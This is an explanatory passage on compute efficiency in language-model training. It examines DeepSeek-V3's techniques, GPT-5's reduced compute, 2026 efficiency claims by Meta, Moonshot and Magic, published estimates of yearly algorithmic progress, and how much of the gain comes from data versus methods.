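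Latent attention mainly saves memory when the model is in use. To generate each token, a transformer uses the earlier ones, normally storing two vectors (a "key" and a "value") for each of them in every attention head. This store becomes very large in a long conversation. DeepSeek's version keeps one short compressed vector per token in each layer, plus a small vector for its position, and rebuilds the keys and values from them. This takes more arithmetic. In V3, attention requires as many operations as the rest of the model once the text is about 5,000 tokens long, compared with about 50,000 in Llama 3 70B. DeepSeek's earlier experiments suggested that the method also improves quality compared with other ways of shrinking the store, but Epoch was unsure how far to trust those results.

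With 8-bit arithmetic, the chips perform the same number of operations but finish them sooner. Most developers had trained with 16-bit numbers, and halving the length of each number theoretically doubles the speed. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so a single extreme value can reduce the precision of every number scaled with it. DeepSeek scaled values in small groups, such as 128 at a time, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also moved running totals into 32-bit form at short intervals and kept sensitive parts, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In tests on two smaller models, the loss stayed within 0.25% of the loss in 16-bit training. Given the compute exponent of about 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, even a loss 0.25% higher would be equivalent to training with only about 5% less compute, which is small compared with the gain from nearly doubling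 the speed.

Multi-token prediction is meant to get more learning out of each token. DeepSeek added a small module that predicts beyond the next token, which provides an extra training signal at each position and may lead the model to plan ahead. The module slightly increases the compute per token, and DeepSeek can discard it after training or use it to speed up the model's answers. DeepSeek says the technique improved benchmark results.

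V3's low training cost and its low FLOP count have partly different causes. A developer who copied the mixture of experts but used 16-bit arithmetic and slower scheduling would need the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and pay much more. Only the FLOP count matters for a compute-equivalent gain, so the dollar figure makes V3 look like a bigger exception to scaling laws than it is.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-5 or the amount of text it trained on. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, "likely" took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. If so, it was the first model in the series to use less than its predecessor. Each earlier generation had used roughly a hundred times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that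 another increase of that size would have brought GPT-5 to about 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI has better evidence about the hardware used to train GPT-4.5 than about the FLOP used to train it. It estimated, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona, that the training cluster had 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and ran for 90 to 165 days. That is 31 to 142 times as many chip-hours as DeepSeek-V3 took. If each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 35% of that, the run took roughly 1 × 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. GPT-5 could have used several times less compute than GPT-4.5 and still far more than DeepSeek-V3.

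Epoch attributes this to a change in post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then new methods for training models to reason made extra post-training compute much more useful. Epoch estimates that these methods gave the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training to $20 million and keep post-training at $2 million. These figures are rough because Epoch had limited data and the saving varies between benchmarks.

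OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself and gotten an even better model, but Epoch thinks the company ran out of time. Reasoning training requires many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model. It also needs practice tasks that take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models kept beating OpenAI's at programming. Josh You of Epoch told Transformer that he thinks OpenAI saw GPT-4.5 as worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models, which it would have considered a disaster. Scaling up post-training on a smaller model was the quickest way to respond.

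As in Amodei's account of R1, the saving was temporary. Epoch cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and further increases would then add heavily to total training compute. In September 2025 Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5, although it noted that a shortage of good text or practice tasks could slow this growth.

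OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The model's much higher scores do not show whether Epoch was right, because they could come from a larger training run, better methods or both. Settling the question would require OpenAI to publish the training compute, or outsiders to estimate it from the cluster as they did for GPT-4.5.

GPT-5 was also less of an exception than the GPT series alone suggests. According to Epoch, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs grew about fivefold a year over that period, which would compound to more than 50-fold growth. Some of these very large models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller rivals. This is better evidence for the substitution claim than a comparison of any two models, because it covers several frontier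 developers. It does not support the independence claim, because these developers did not hold their total compute steady.

### The claims of 2026

In 2026, Meta, Moonshot and Magic each reported an efficiency gain. All three measured it with scaling-law curves rather than by comparing two finished models.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt its pre-training over nine months, changing the architecture, the optimiser and the data. To measure the gain, Meta trained a series of small models with the new recipe and fitted a scaling law to the results. From this it calculated that the recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute Maverick had used.

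That figure describes the recipe, not the released model. Meta did not say how much compute it used to train Muse Spark, and according to *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, it also kept the parameter count, architecture and training data secret. The model ranked fourth on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent combination of benchmarks. This confirms that Muse Spark was strong, but we can't use it to check the factor of ten without knowing its training compute.

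The size of the gain depends heavily on the baseline. The start-up Magic read a second figure from Meta's announcement, a gain of about 3.3 times over Kimi K2, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. If both figures are right, Maverick needed about three times as much compute as Kimi K2 for the same performance. A good part of Meta's tenfold gain would then come from catching up with recipes that other companies already had.

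Moonshot claims a smaller gain. The abstract of *Kimi K3* (2026) reports "an approximately 2.5x improvement in overall scaling efficiency over Kimi K2". The Kimi announcement credits a new form of attention and a new way for each layer to draw on earlier ones, which improve the flow of information through the model. It also credits a sparser mixture of experts, with 16 of 896 active, and refined training methods and data. A summary by arxiviq, *Kimi K3*, says the factor comes from scaling-law curves in Moonshot's technical report. The baseline is again the developer's previous model, but Kimi K2 is a stronger baseline than Meta's.

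Kimi K3 was not trained on modest compute. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that the older model had 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. K3 has 104 billion active parameters, so each training token takes over three times as much compute. Even if Moonshot used no more text than before, the run took about 10²⁵ FLOP. With the 2.5-fold efficiency gain, K3's effective compute would be about eight times that of K2. Moonshot found a better recipe and used it for a larger run, as Amodei would expect. The company says K3 still trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Outside rankings support its claim that the model is strong, and arxiviq reports that K3 placed fourth on the Artificial Analysis index, but these rankings do not test the 2.5-fold gain.

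The boldest claim comes from Magic, which wants to build AI that can program and do AI research. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) reports that the company matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about 50 times fewer FLOP, for around $0.5 million.

The compute figures are consistent with one another. V4 Pro has 49 billion active parameters according to NVIDIA, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens according to the research firm SemiAnalysis, so its pre-training took at least 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A fiftieth of that is 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Magic says its run used around half of GPT-3's compute, or about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, which is close to that figure. The price is also believable. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training got about 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, and at that rate Magic's run would have cost roughly $0.3 million.

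It is much less certain whether the two models match in ability. Magic measured bits per byte, a form of loss that allows fair comparison between models that divide text into tokens differently. The test text was private code, recent research papers, and worked solutions to mathematics problems, all of which Magic had kept out of training. Magic then estimated how much compute its own recipe would need to equal each rival model.

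| Test text | Factor against DeepSeek V4 Pro | Factor against Kimi K2 | Factor against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Recent research papers | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 127 | 58 | 15 |

The lowest of these factors is 15, which would be extraordinary if correct, but the factors come from small differences in loss. On private code, Magic's loss fell by only 4% when it increased its compute tenfold. If the test code suited Magic's training data well enough to lower its loss by 4%, a true factor of 5 would appear as 50. This is plausible because the code came from Magic's own codebase and from other start-ups, and the company deliberately favours training data on programming and AI research over subjects such as local news and sport. The factors for research papers and mathematics solutions are somewhat less sensitive to this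 problem, because a tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss on them by about 6% and 9% respectively.

Magic removed test documents that overlapped with its training data, and it prepared the test papers with different software so that its model would not benefit from familiar formatting. An outside company, Fireworks, checked the rivals' scores, which rules out one way of accidentally understating them. Magic is the only source for its own scores and FLOP count.

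DeepSeek also had reasons not to minimise training compute. It trained V4 Pro on about 650 tokens per active parameter, probably in part to keep a widely used model cheap to run. If Magic's models were closer to the most efficient ratio, DeepSeek's choice explains some of the difference. The test compares how well base models predict text, so it does not show that Magic could turn its model into an assistant as good as DeepSeek's.

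Magic says it then scaled its recipe up another tenfold, for about $4 million, and that the resulting model beat every open base model it tested on these measures. The most useful next step would be for an independent group to test that larger model on text Magic did not choose.

### How the cases compare

In the table, the factor is how many times more compute the comparator used, or would need, for similar or lower performance.

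| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Comparator | Factor | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3 70B | about 2 | Good: published details, checked by Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Largest Llama 3 model | about 12 | Good on compute; the developer's own tests on ability |
| GPT-5 | Undisclosed | GPT-4.5 | above 1, size unknown | Outside estimate from indirect evidence |
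| Muse Spark's recipe | Undisclosed | Llama 4 Maverick | over 10 | Developer's claim from small models; weak baseline |
| Kimi K3's recipe | About 10²⁵ if it used as much text as K2 | Kimi K2 | about 2.5 | Developer's claim from scaling-law curves |
| Magic's base model | About 1.6–1.9 × 10²³ | DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model | about 50 | Developer's claim on private text; only the rivals' scores checked outside |

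The smallest reported gain is the best documented. The larger ones could still be real, but most involve a weak baseline, a favourable choice of tests, or a measurement that nobody outside the company has repeated. Several companies have independently reported gains well above a factor of 1, and it would be surprising if all of them were wrong. But the evidence for a factor of 2 or 3 is much stronger than for a factor of 50.

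### One training run and a laboratory's total compute

Every figure in that table is for a final training run or an estimate of one, and a laboratory's total compute is much larger. Epoch AI concluded from media reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 compute for experiments, rather than for training the models it released or serving them to customers. It estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion that year on research and development compute, including final runs. Epoch's rough cost estimates for the GPT-4.5 run range from an illustrative $200 million to slightly under $500 million, so even this unusually large run would be no more than a tenth of that year's total.

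DeepSeek's accounts show a similar gap on a smaller scale. Its $5.6 million figure leaves out experiments such as its test of 8-bit arithmetic. The larger of the two test models was similar to DeepSeek-V2, which has 21 billion active parameters, and it was trained on about a trillion tokens. Checking this one technique by training the model once with 8-bit numbers and once with 16-bit numbers would take about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or nearly 8% of V3's pre-training compute. If DeepSeek had 50,000 chips, as reports suggested, they could have supplied 438 million chip-hours in a year, and the final V3 run took 0.6% of that. The true share is higher, because the company probably did not have all the chips for a full year and used some to serve customers, but it is still likely to be small.

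The cost of the final run is a fair guide to what a company must pay to reproduce a published recipe, because it can skip most of the experiments. Estimating how much compute it takes to find the next recipe requires the total, including experiments. GPT-5's final run probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025.

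## How fast the compute needed for a given ability falls

Better methods had been reducing the compute needed for a given ability every year before DeepSeek trained V3. If the yearly reduction was large, people should have expected a capable model trained on modest compute by the end of 2024, but if it was small, V3 needs a special explanation. Published estimates of the reduction range from 1.6x to about 60x a year, and much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers made the estimates.

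Most studies of this rate use records of existing models. Some choose a level of ability, find the first model that reached it, and then track the later models that reached it with the least compute. Others fit a single formula to all the models, predicting ability from compute and release date.

### Following the cheapest model

In the first approach, researchers plot the training compute of models that reached a given score against their release dates. The slope of a line through the points gives the yearly rate at which the compute needed for that score falls. This requires few assumptions about how compute and ability are related.

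The drawback is that few models qualify for any one line. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried the approach at ten overlapping levels of ability. The estimated fall in compute ranged from 2x to 400x a year, with a median of about 10x, and they consider the method quite unreliable. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, with similar ability and roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, in a year. Methods did not improve fivefold that month. xAI had probably used far more compute than it needed, so a line that starts from Grok 4 overstates later progress.

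Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, tracked the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of ability with the least training compute. The compute needed fell by a median of 16x a year across those levels, according to Epoch AI, and by an average of nearly 60x a year when he weighted each level by his confidence in it. The estimate for one level was 30,000x a year. A critic suspected that the high rates came from including Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3 model, which are both thought to have used compute inefficiently. When Scher removed them, the median stayed at about 16x and the weighted average fell to 44x. His overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

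Errors in the compute figures also push these estimates upwards. A recent model whose compute is underestimated seems to have needed unusually little, so it helps determine the estimate, while one whose compute is overestimated usually drops out of the calculation.

Later models may also do better on a test because developers trained them on similar material. Ho and colleagues checked for this by comparing tests that leading developers report with tests that they do not. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the reported tests, on a scale where GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the difference could be due to chance. But by their central estimate of how scores rise with compute, a gain of 0.12 units is equivalent to doubling the compute. Training on similar material could therefore substantially distort the estimated compute saving even if its effect on scores is too small to detect.

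### Fitting a formula

For several years the standard figure was about 3x a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. Its dataset has about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with their loss on Wikipedia articles and on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. The researchers took the Chinchilla formula and assumed that each parameter and each training token became more useful at a constant yearly rate:

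loss = A / (N × e^(gt))^α + B / (D × e^(ht))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates for parameters and data. Because training compute is proportional to N × D, efficiency grows at the sum of the two rates. The fit implied that the compute needed for a given loss halves every 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7x reduction per year (1.8x to 6.3x).

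The interval depends heavily on the choice of formula. The researchers tried about 90 versions. Pooling the ten best gave a similar halving time of 7.8 months, but with an interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months, or a gain of 1.6x to 256x a year. They note that their rate implies a 22,000-fold gain between 2014 and 2023, while no pair of models in their data shows even a 10,000-fold gain. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out later gains from reinforcement learning.

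Ho and colleagues wanted an estimate that covered recent models and ordinary tests. No single test can compare models from GPT-2 to GPT-5, because older models fail hard tests and newer models get nearly everything right on easy ones, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. In their formula, a model's score depends on the gap between its ability and the test's difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal. Fitting all the scores together puts every model on one scale, even those with no tests in common.

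They then assumed that ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

The slope k measures how much additional compute helps, and b measures the quality of the recipe. The estimate of k, 0.168, is an average across the first three generations of Meta's Llama models, which were used because models within a generation share nearly the same recipe and differ mainly in compute. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

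This result is very sensitive to the slope k. The first two Llama generations gave rates of 5x and 4x, but the third had a lower k and gave 20x, because if compute helps less, better recipes must explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues do not know why the third generation differs. When they estimated k from all models, the rate fell to 2.7x. That figure is probably too low, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so k includes some of the recipes' contribution. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20x. Estimates from the same models therefore range from about 3x to 20x, depending on how one separates the effect of compute from that of other improvements made over the same period.

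The formula also assumes that a better recipe reduces the compute needed by the same factor at every scale. Ho (2024), in *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress*, compares the extra compute that 2020 methods would need to match 2024 models with the compute that 2024 methods would save in matching 2020 models. If the saving grows with scale, the first comparison gives a larger factor because it is made at a higher level of ability, and no single yearly rate is correct for both.

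GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b provide a rough check on these formulas because they were trained with the same amount of compute but score very differently on MMLU. Epoch AI used other GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, then converted that factor to a yearly rate. The result is 2x to 5x a year, which is roughly consistent with the 3x estimate. However, gpt-oss-20b also reasons at length before it answers, which uses compute that the training figure doesn't include.

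### Laboratories of unequal quality

The 3x study used the date as a proxy for the quality of a training recipe, which in effect treats all laboratories as equally good in any given year. Whitfill (2025) argued in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this could bias the result badly, because laboratories decide how much to train after seeing how well their methods work.

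Estimates of how fast methods improve can be wrong if a laboratory's skill is related to how much data it uses. If skilled laboratories use little data while weaker ones use a lot to make up for poor methods, a researcher comparing their models would see that much more data lowers loss only slightly. The researcher would then underestimate the effect of scale and attribute too much of the improvement in models over the years to better methods. If skilled laboratories instead use the most data, the researcher would attribute too little to methods. Whitfill thinks either pattern is possible. In his simulation, a true rate of 45% a year could appear as 93% under the first pattern or 16.5% under the second.

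Whitfill also offers some evidence that the 3x figure is too high. Controlled experiments, in which one team keeps its methods fixed, give a data exponent β of about 0.37, while the study estimated about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is calculated by dividing by β, he estimates as a first pass that the study overstates the exponential growth rate ninefold. Correcting for this would reduce 3x a year to about 1.13x.

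The true bias is probably much smaller. The study's preferred formula leaves out E, the part of the loss that no model can remove, whereas the experiments include it. A curve without that floor needs a lower exponent to flatten out. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted curves without a floor, and their exponent for compute was only about 0.05. The study reports that putting E back hardly changes the halving time. Whitfill himself warns that the two estimates could differ for many reasons. Still, Anson Ho, the study's joint first author, has called the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". His later work with the Llama models partly avoids the problem, since one developer trained them all, but it estimates k from only 12 models.

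Laboratories of the same period can differ greatly in how much compute they need to reach the same ability, and newer models are not always more efficient. A commenter on a post by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compared DeepMind's Gopher models of 2021 with two open families from 2023, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia. Gopher reached the same score on HellaSwag, the common-sense test, with roughly a tenth of the compute. Byrnes suspects the reason is better training text, since DeepMind used about 20 times as much text from books.

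### What the measured rate means

Byrnes (2026) argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that a rate of efficiency gain can be accurate and still mislead people about how quickly researchers are inventing things. In Byrnes's example, developers switch from an older architecture to the transformer in 2018 and then change only the scale. If the transformer's advantage is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale, a fitted formula would show a further tenfold efficiency gain over those seven years, or nearly 40% a year, even though nobody has improved the method since 2018.

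He estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He treats better data separately and gives no yearly rate for it. He says he is not an expert in training language models, and he raised this estimate from a factor of 3–5 after commenters criticized it. One of them listed about 15 techniques that his main source had not tested. Another objected that the 3x study includes models trained at different dates with similar compute, so a fit should show no progress if the later models were no better. This is right in principle, but compute rose so closely with date that the data cannot separate their effects well.

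Byrnes also doubts Amodei's figure of 4x a year, which would compound to about 16,000-fold over seven years. He suspects that it counts some improvements twice. For example, when a company adds chips, they may spend more time waiting for one another until its engineers restore the old efficiency. Amodei might count that fix as a better method, while someone else counts the new chips as more compute. A commenter replied that Amodei was giving the current rate and had put it at only 1.68x in 2020. This partly answers the compounding argument, but only if progress has sped up a lot since then.

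The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming contest, allows a cleaner measurement. Competitors train a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as they can on eight H100 chips. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach (2026) estimated that improvements with data and model size held fixed amounted to 1.6x a year between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 30-fold in total. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) inferred a similar figure from small-scale experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Including better data and better use of it raises the rate to around 2.2x a year, though Gundlach had little evidence for the contribution from data.

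Almost all the time saved in the contest came from doing fewer operations rather than from faster software. But competitors can use tricks that work only on this model and this target, which would make the 1.6x figure too high. Testing on such a small model also misses methods that help mainly in large runs, which would make the figure too low for frontier models.

The gap between 1.6x and 3x may be smaller than it looks, since the contest leaves out better data and gains that depend on scale. Still, in the world Byrnes imagines, nobody in 2025 could match a 2020 transformer with less compute, however fast the measured rate of progress. If much of the historical 3x arose in that way, we should expect smaller savings when both models are transformers, and a large saving would be more surprising than it first appears.

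### Catching up and moving the frontier

Catch-up efficiency is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level of ability that some model has already reached. It determines how soon a smaller company can afford to match last year's best model. Forecasts of the best models instead require an estimate of how much ability at the frontier would rise with better methods and the same amount of compute.

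Catch-up could easily be faster. A follower knows the goal is possible, can often read how others reached it, and can train on the outputs of the model that got there first. Epoch AI points out that such savings do not carry over to the frontier. If the largest existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP, learning from it may produce an equally good model with 10²⁴, but it does not show how to build a better model with 10²⁵.

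Nobody can measure the frontier gain directly, because that would require training an old recipe with today's compute. The closest substitute is the change in b that Ho and colleagues estimated. They found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year, while better recipes at fixed compute would have added about 0.3 units, with estimates from 0.1 to 0.5. Taken at face value, these figures imply that frontier models would have kept improving at over half their actual pace if compute had stopped growing.

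That would strongly support the independence claim, but only if researchers would have found the same improvements without growing compute for experiments and larger models to learn from. The earlier study is less favourable to the claim, attributing 60% to 95% of the fall in loss since 2012 to greater scale and the rest to better methods. The results differ partly because developers in those years were increasing compute enormously from a very low starting point. Neither result shows what would happen after compute stopped growing.

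### DeepSeek against the trend

GPT-4 is a good starting point for testing DeepSeek-V3, since it was the first model to reach its level of ability. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and outsiders estimate that it took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 after using 3.3 × 10²⁴. If we treat the two as equally able, the compute needed fell sixfold in 21 months:

6^(12/21) ≈ 2.8x a year

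If GPT-4's true training compute were half or double the estimate, the rate would be about 1.9x or 4.2x a year. A larger uncertainty is whether the two models are equally capable, since V3 is probably better. DeepSeek presented V3 as comparable to GPT-4o, which Ho and colleagues place 0.17 units above the original GPT-4. At their average slope, that difference corresponds to a factor of e^(0.17/0.168), or about 2.75, in compute. This would raise the saving to roughly 17-fold, or 5x a year.

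The table compares these results with the published rates. In a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter, Anson Ho gave his own best guess as 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. This is higher than the older estimate of 3x partly because it includes post-training.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Stated range | Expected saving after 21 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and model size | 1.6x | None given | 2.3-fold |
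| Gundlach, with better data | 2.2x | None given | 4-fold |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3x | 1.8x to 6.3x | 7-fold |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6x | 1x to 50x | 23-fold |
| Anson Ho's best guess, from Epoch AI | 10x | 2x to 50x | 56-fold |
| Scher's median, from Epoch AI | 16x | 2x to 200x around his overall guess of 20x | 128-fold |

A sixfold saving is slightly less than the old standard rate predicts. A 17-fold saving is more than that rate predicts, but less than Ho and colleagues' central estimate and far less than Anson Ho's best guess. Only the contest figures make V3 clearly exceptional, and they come from very small models. V3's better-documented advantage over Llama 3 70B doesn't make it clearly exceptional, because a twofold saving over eight months is also 2.8x a year.

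The estimated rate depends on which model V3 is compared with. V3 used nearly twelve times less compute than the largest Llama 3 model, which Meta had released only five months earlier, and that implies a fall of about 350x a year. But GPT-4 had reached roughly the same level more than a year before that Llama model, with about half the compute. Much of the apparent fall therefore comes from comparing V3 with a model that reached this level late and used a lot of compute to do it.

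So V3 gives little reason to think that the trend broke in December 2024. DeepSeek found real savings, including its sparse mixture of experts, but the trend continues only if developers keep finding savings like these. V3 was news partly because a Chinese company with restricted access to chips was keeping pace with the efficiency frontier. This test does not cover R1, which appeared only four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model, o1. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, so nobody can calculate how much compute R1 saved by comparison.

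In 2026, Meta claimed a gain of over tenfold in compute efficiency relative to Maverick, a model it had released a year earlier. That is close to Anson Ho's best guess for a year's progress, and Maverick was a weak baseline, which inflates the gain. Magic claimed a 50-fold gain over one of DeepSeek's recent models, which would be a clear break from the trend. A factor of 50 equals about 20 months of progress at 10x a year, or three and a half years at 3x.

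## Whether the savings come from better methods or better data

If the compute needed for a given ability falls 3x or 10x a year, the cause could be better networks and training methods, better training text, or both. In August 2025 Beren Millidge argued that much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is really progress in data. His case is clearest for pre-training, because he sees few new methods there that made much difference.

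The methods he lists are more stable attention, a finer division of mixture-of-experts layers, and perhaps Muon, a newer optimiser. Others rate these more highly than he does. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum commenter's reply to Byrnes, written largely with Claude, credits Muon alone with a roughly twofold saving.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs far better. He thinks that even with unlimited text of the kind Llama 2 was trained on, a developer would need many orders of magnitude more compute to match Qwen3. He also points to Microsoft's phi models, which improved greatly while staying about the same size, and to Scale AI and Surge AI, two data-labelling companies that each earn about $1 billion a year, mostly from AI labs. Much of that labelling probably goes into post-training,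 so it is weak evidence about pre-training.

Millidge uses "better data" to mean text that resembles the tasks developers care about or, in his cynical version, the tests. He compares the result to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores. A child drilled by their parents for an exam will beat an equally gifted child who has never seen such an exam, even if the exact questions are new to both.

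The Qwen3 comparison is weaker than it looks. Qwen3's training used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama 2's, so even the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 took over four times as much training compute as Llama 2-7B. Millidge admits that his evidence is "theoretically just vibes" and proposes testing the idea by training old and new architectures on both old and new data at equal compute.

### Old recipes on new data

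In September 2026 Patel and Han published an experiment of this kind. For each year from 2019 to 2025 they chose one published model recipe and one public text dataset. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and include changes to the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule and the layers of the network. The datasets run from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger selection from the web.

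They trained models at five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP, varying the model size within each budget to find the best split between parameters and tokens. They used the same tokeniser throughout and tuned the learning rate for the different recipes. They compared the models on OLMES, an average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice questions. Comparing loss would have been unfair because a model does best on text like its own training text.

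*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates compute-equivalent gain by dividing the compute the 2019 baseline used to reach a given score by the least compute needed to reach the same score with the newer recipe or text. For example, if reaching a score takes 10¹⁹ FLOP with the old text and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ with the new text, the gain is 12. The gain can differ at other budgets, so the paper treats it as a function of compute.

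| What changed between 2019 and 2025 | Gain over six years | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training text only | 12.0 | 1.51x (1.45x to 1.57x) |
| Model recipe only | 3.7 | 1.24x (1.19x to 1.29x) |
| Both | about 15, from the yearly rate | 1.57x (1.49x to 1.65x) |

Patel and Han concluded that the gains from better methods and better data are mostly independent. They trained each of the 49 combinations of recipe and text once at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, then fitted a model that gives each recipe and each body of text a fixed number of points. The sum of the two explained 88% of the variation in scores. The rest comes from noise and from cases where a recipe suits a particular text. So a developer with an old recipe would have gained about as many points from the new text as a developer with a new recipe.

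However, the compute savings are not independent in this way. If they multiplied, changing both methods and data would give a gain of about 44x, but the joint rate compounds to only about 15x. One possible reason is that the saving depends on how steeply scores rise with compute, and this slope can differ between combinations of methods and data. If the three figures are comparable, new methods save only another 1.25x for someone who already has the new text, while new text saves another 4x for someone who already has the new methods. Data contributes more whichever is changed first, but how much more depends on the order.

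The largest compute budget was about 1/330,000 of DeepSeek-V3's, and Patel and Han expect data quality to matter less in large models. A small network has little capacity, so its developer must be careful about what it learns, while a large one can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of poor text.

The results also depend on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, which draws on 22 sources including patents, medical papers and parliamentary proceedings, did much worse than those trained on the older OpenWebText, probably because such material helps little with general multiple-choice questions. Patel and Han say tests of coding or problem-solving would have given very different numbers. They also think the uncertainty about the model recipes is larger than their intervals suggest, because they could do only limited tuning of each recipe.

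Their most important caveat is that the experiment captures little or none of the benefit of methods that make larger runs possible. As runs get larger, training can become unstable or too slow, and the chips can run out of memory. Much research on models went into solving these problems, for instance with more stable layers and faster attention software, but few of them arise in a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP. Without that research, a run the size of DeepSeek-V3's might have been impossible, whatever text it was trained on.

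Some evidence suggests that data still matters a great deal in larger runs. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) cites tests in which Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using about 4.8 × 10²² FLOP per model. The average score over ten tasks was 53.2 with one public dataset, 57.0 with another and 60.1 with a third. That spread of about 7 points is larger than the gain from the new type of layer that the paper proposes. However, the layer is only one architectural change, and a difference in points is not a compute-equivalent gain.

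### How better text saves compute

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) give the clearest account of how developers improve web text. They fixed the training recipe at each of several scales and varied only the text, starting from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their main score, Core, averages results on 22 tasks, with 0 for guessing and 100 for perfect performance.

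The first step is extraction, which separates the text of a page from the code around it. Most public datasets had used text that Common Crawl had already extracted. Using a stricter program on the same archive raised Core from 20.7 to 24.1, with no change to the model. The next steps are to filter out spam with simple rules and remove duplicates. A duplicate takes as much compute to process as a new page but teaches the model less, and repetition makes the model more likely to memorise text. Li and colleagues tried two ways of finding duplicates and got nearly the same results.

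The quality classifier, a small program that scores each page by its words and word pairs, made the biggest difference. The researchers trained it on about 200,000 good examples and as many random web pages, then kept the 10% of pages it rated highest. The good examples were instructions with answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on pages selected this way scored 41.0 on Core, compared with 35.7 when Wikipedia articles were the good examples. Ranking pages by how many others link to them did worse than no ranking. Human judgments of quality were also of limited use.

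Mixing in other sources had less predictable effects. Developers often add Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers to web text. Adding them raised the scores of the weaker datasets by up to 2.2 points but lowered the score of the carefully filtered one by 1.2.

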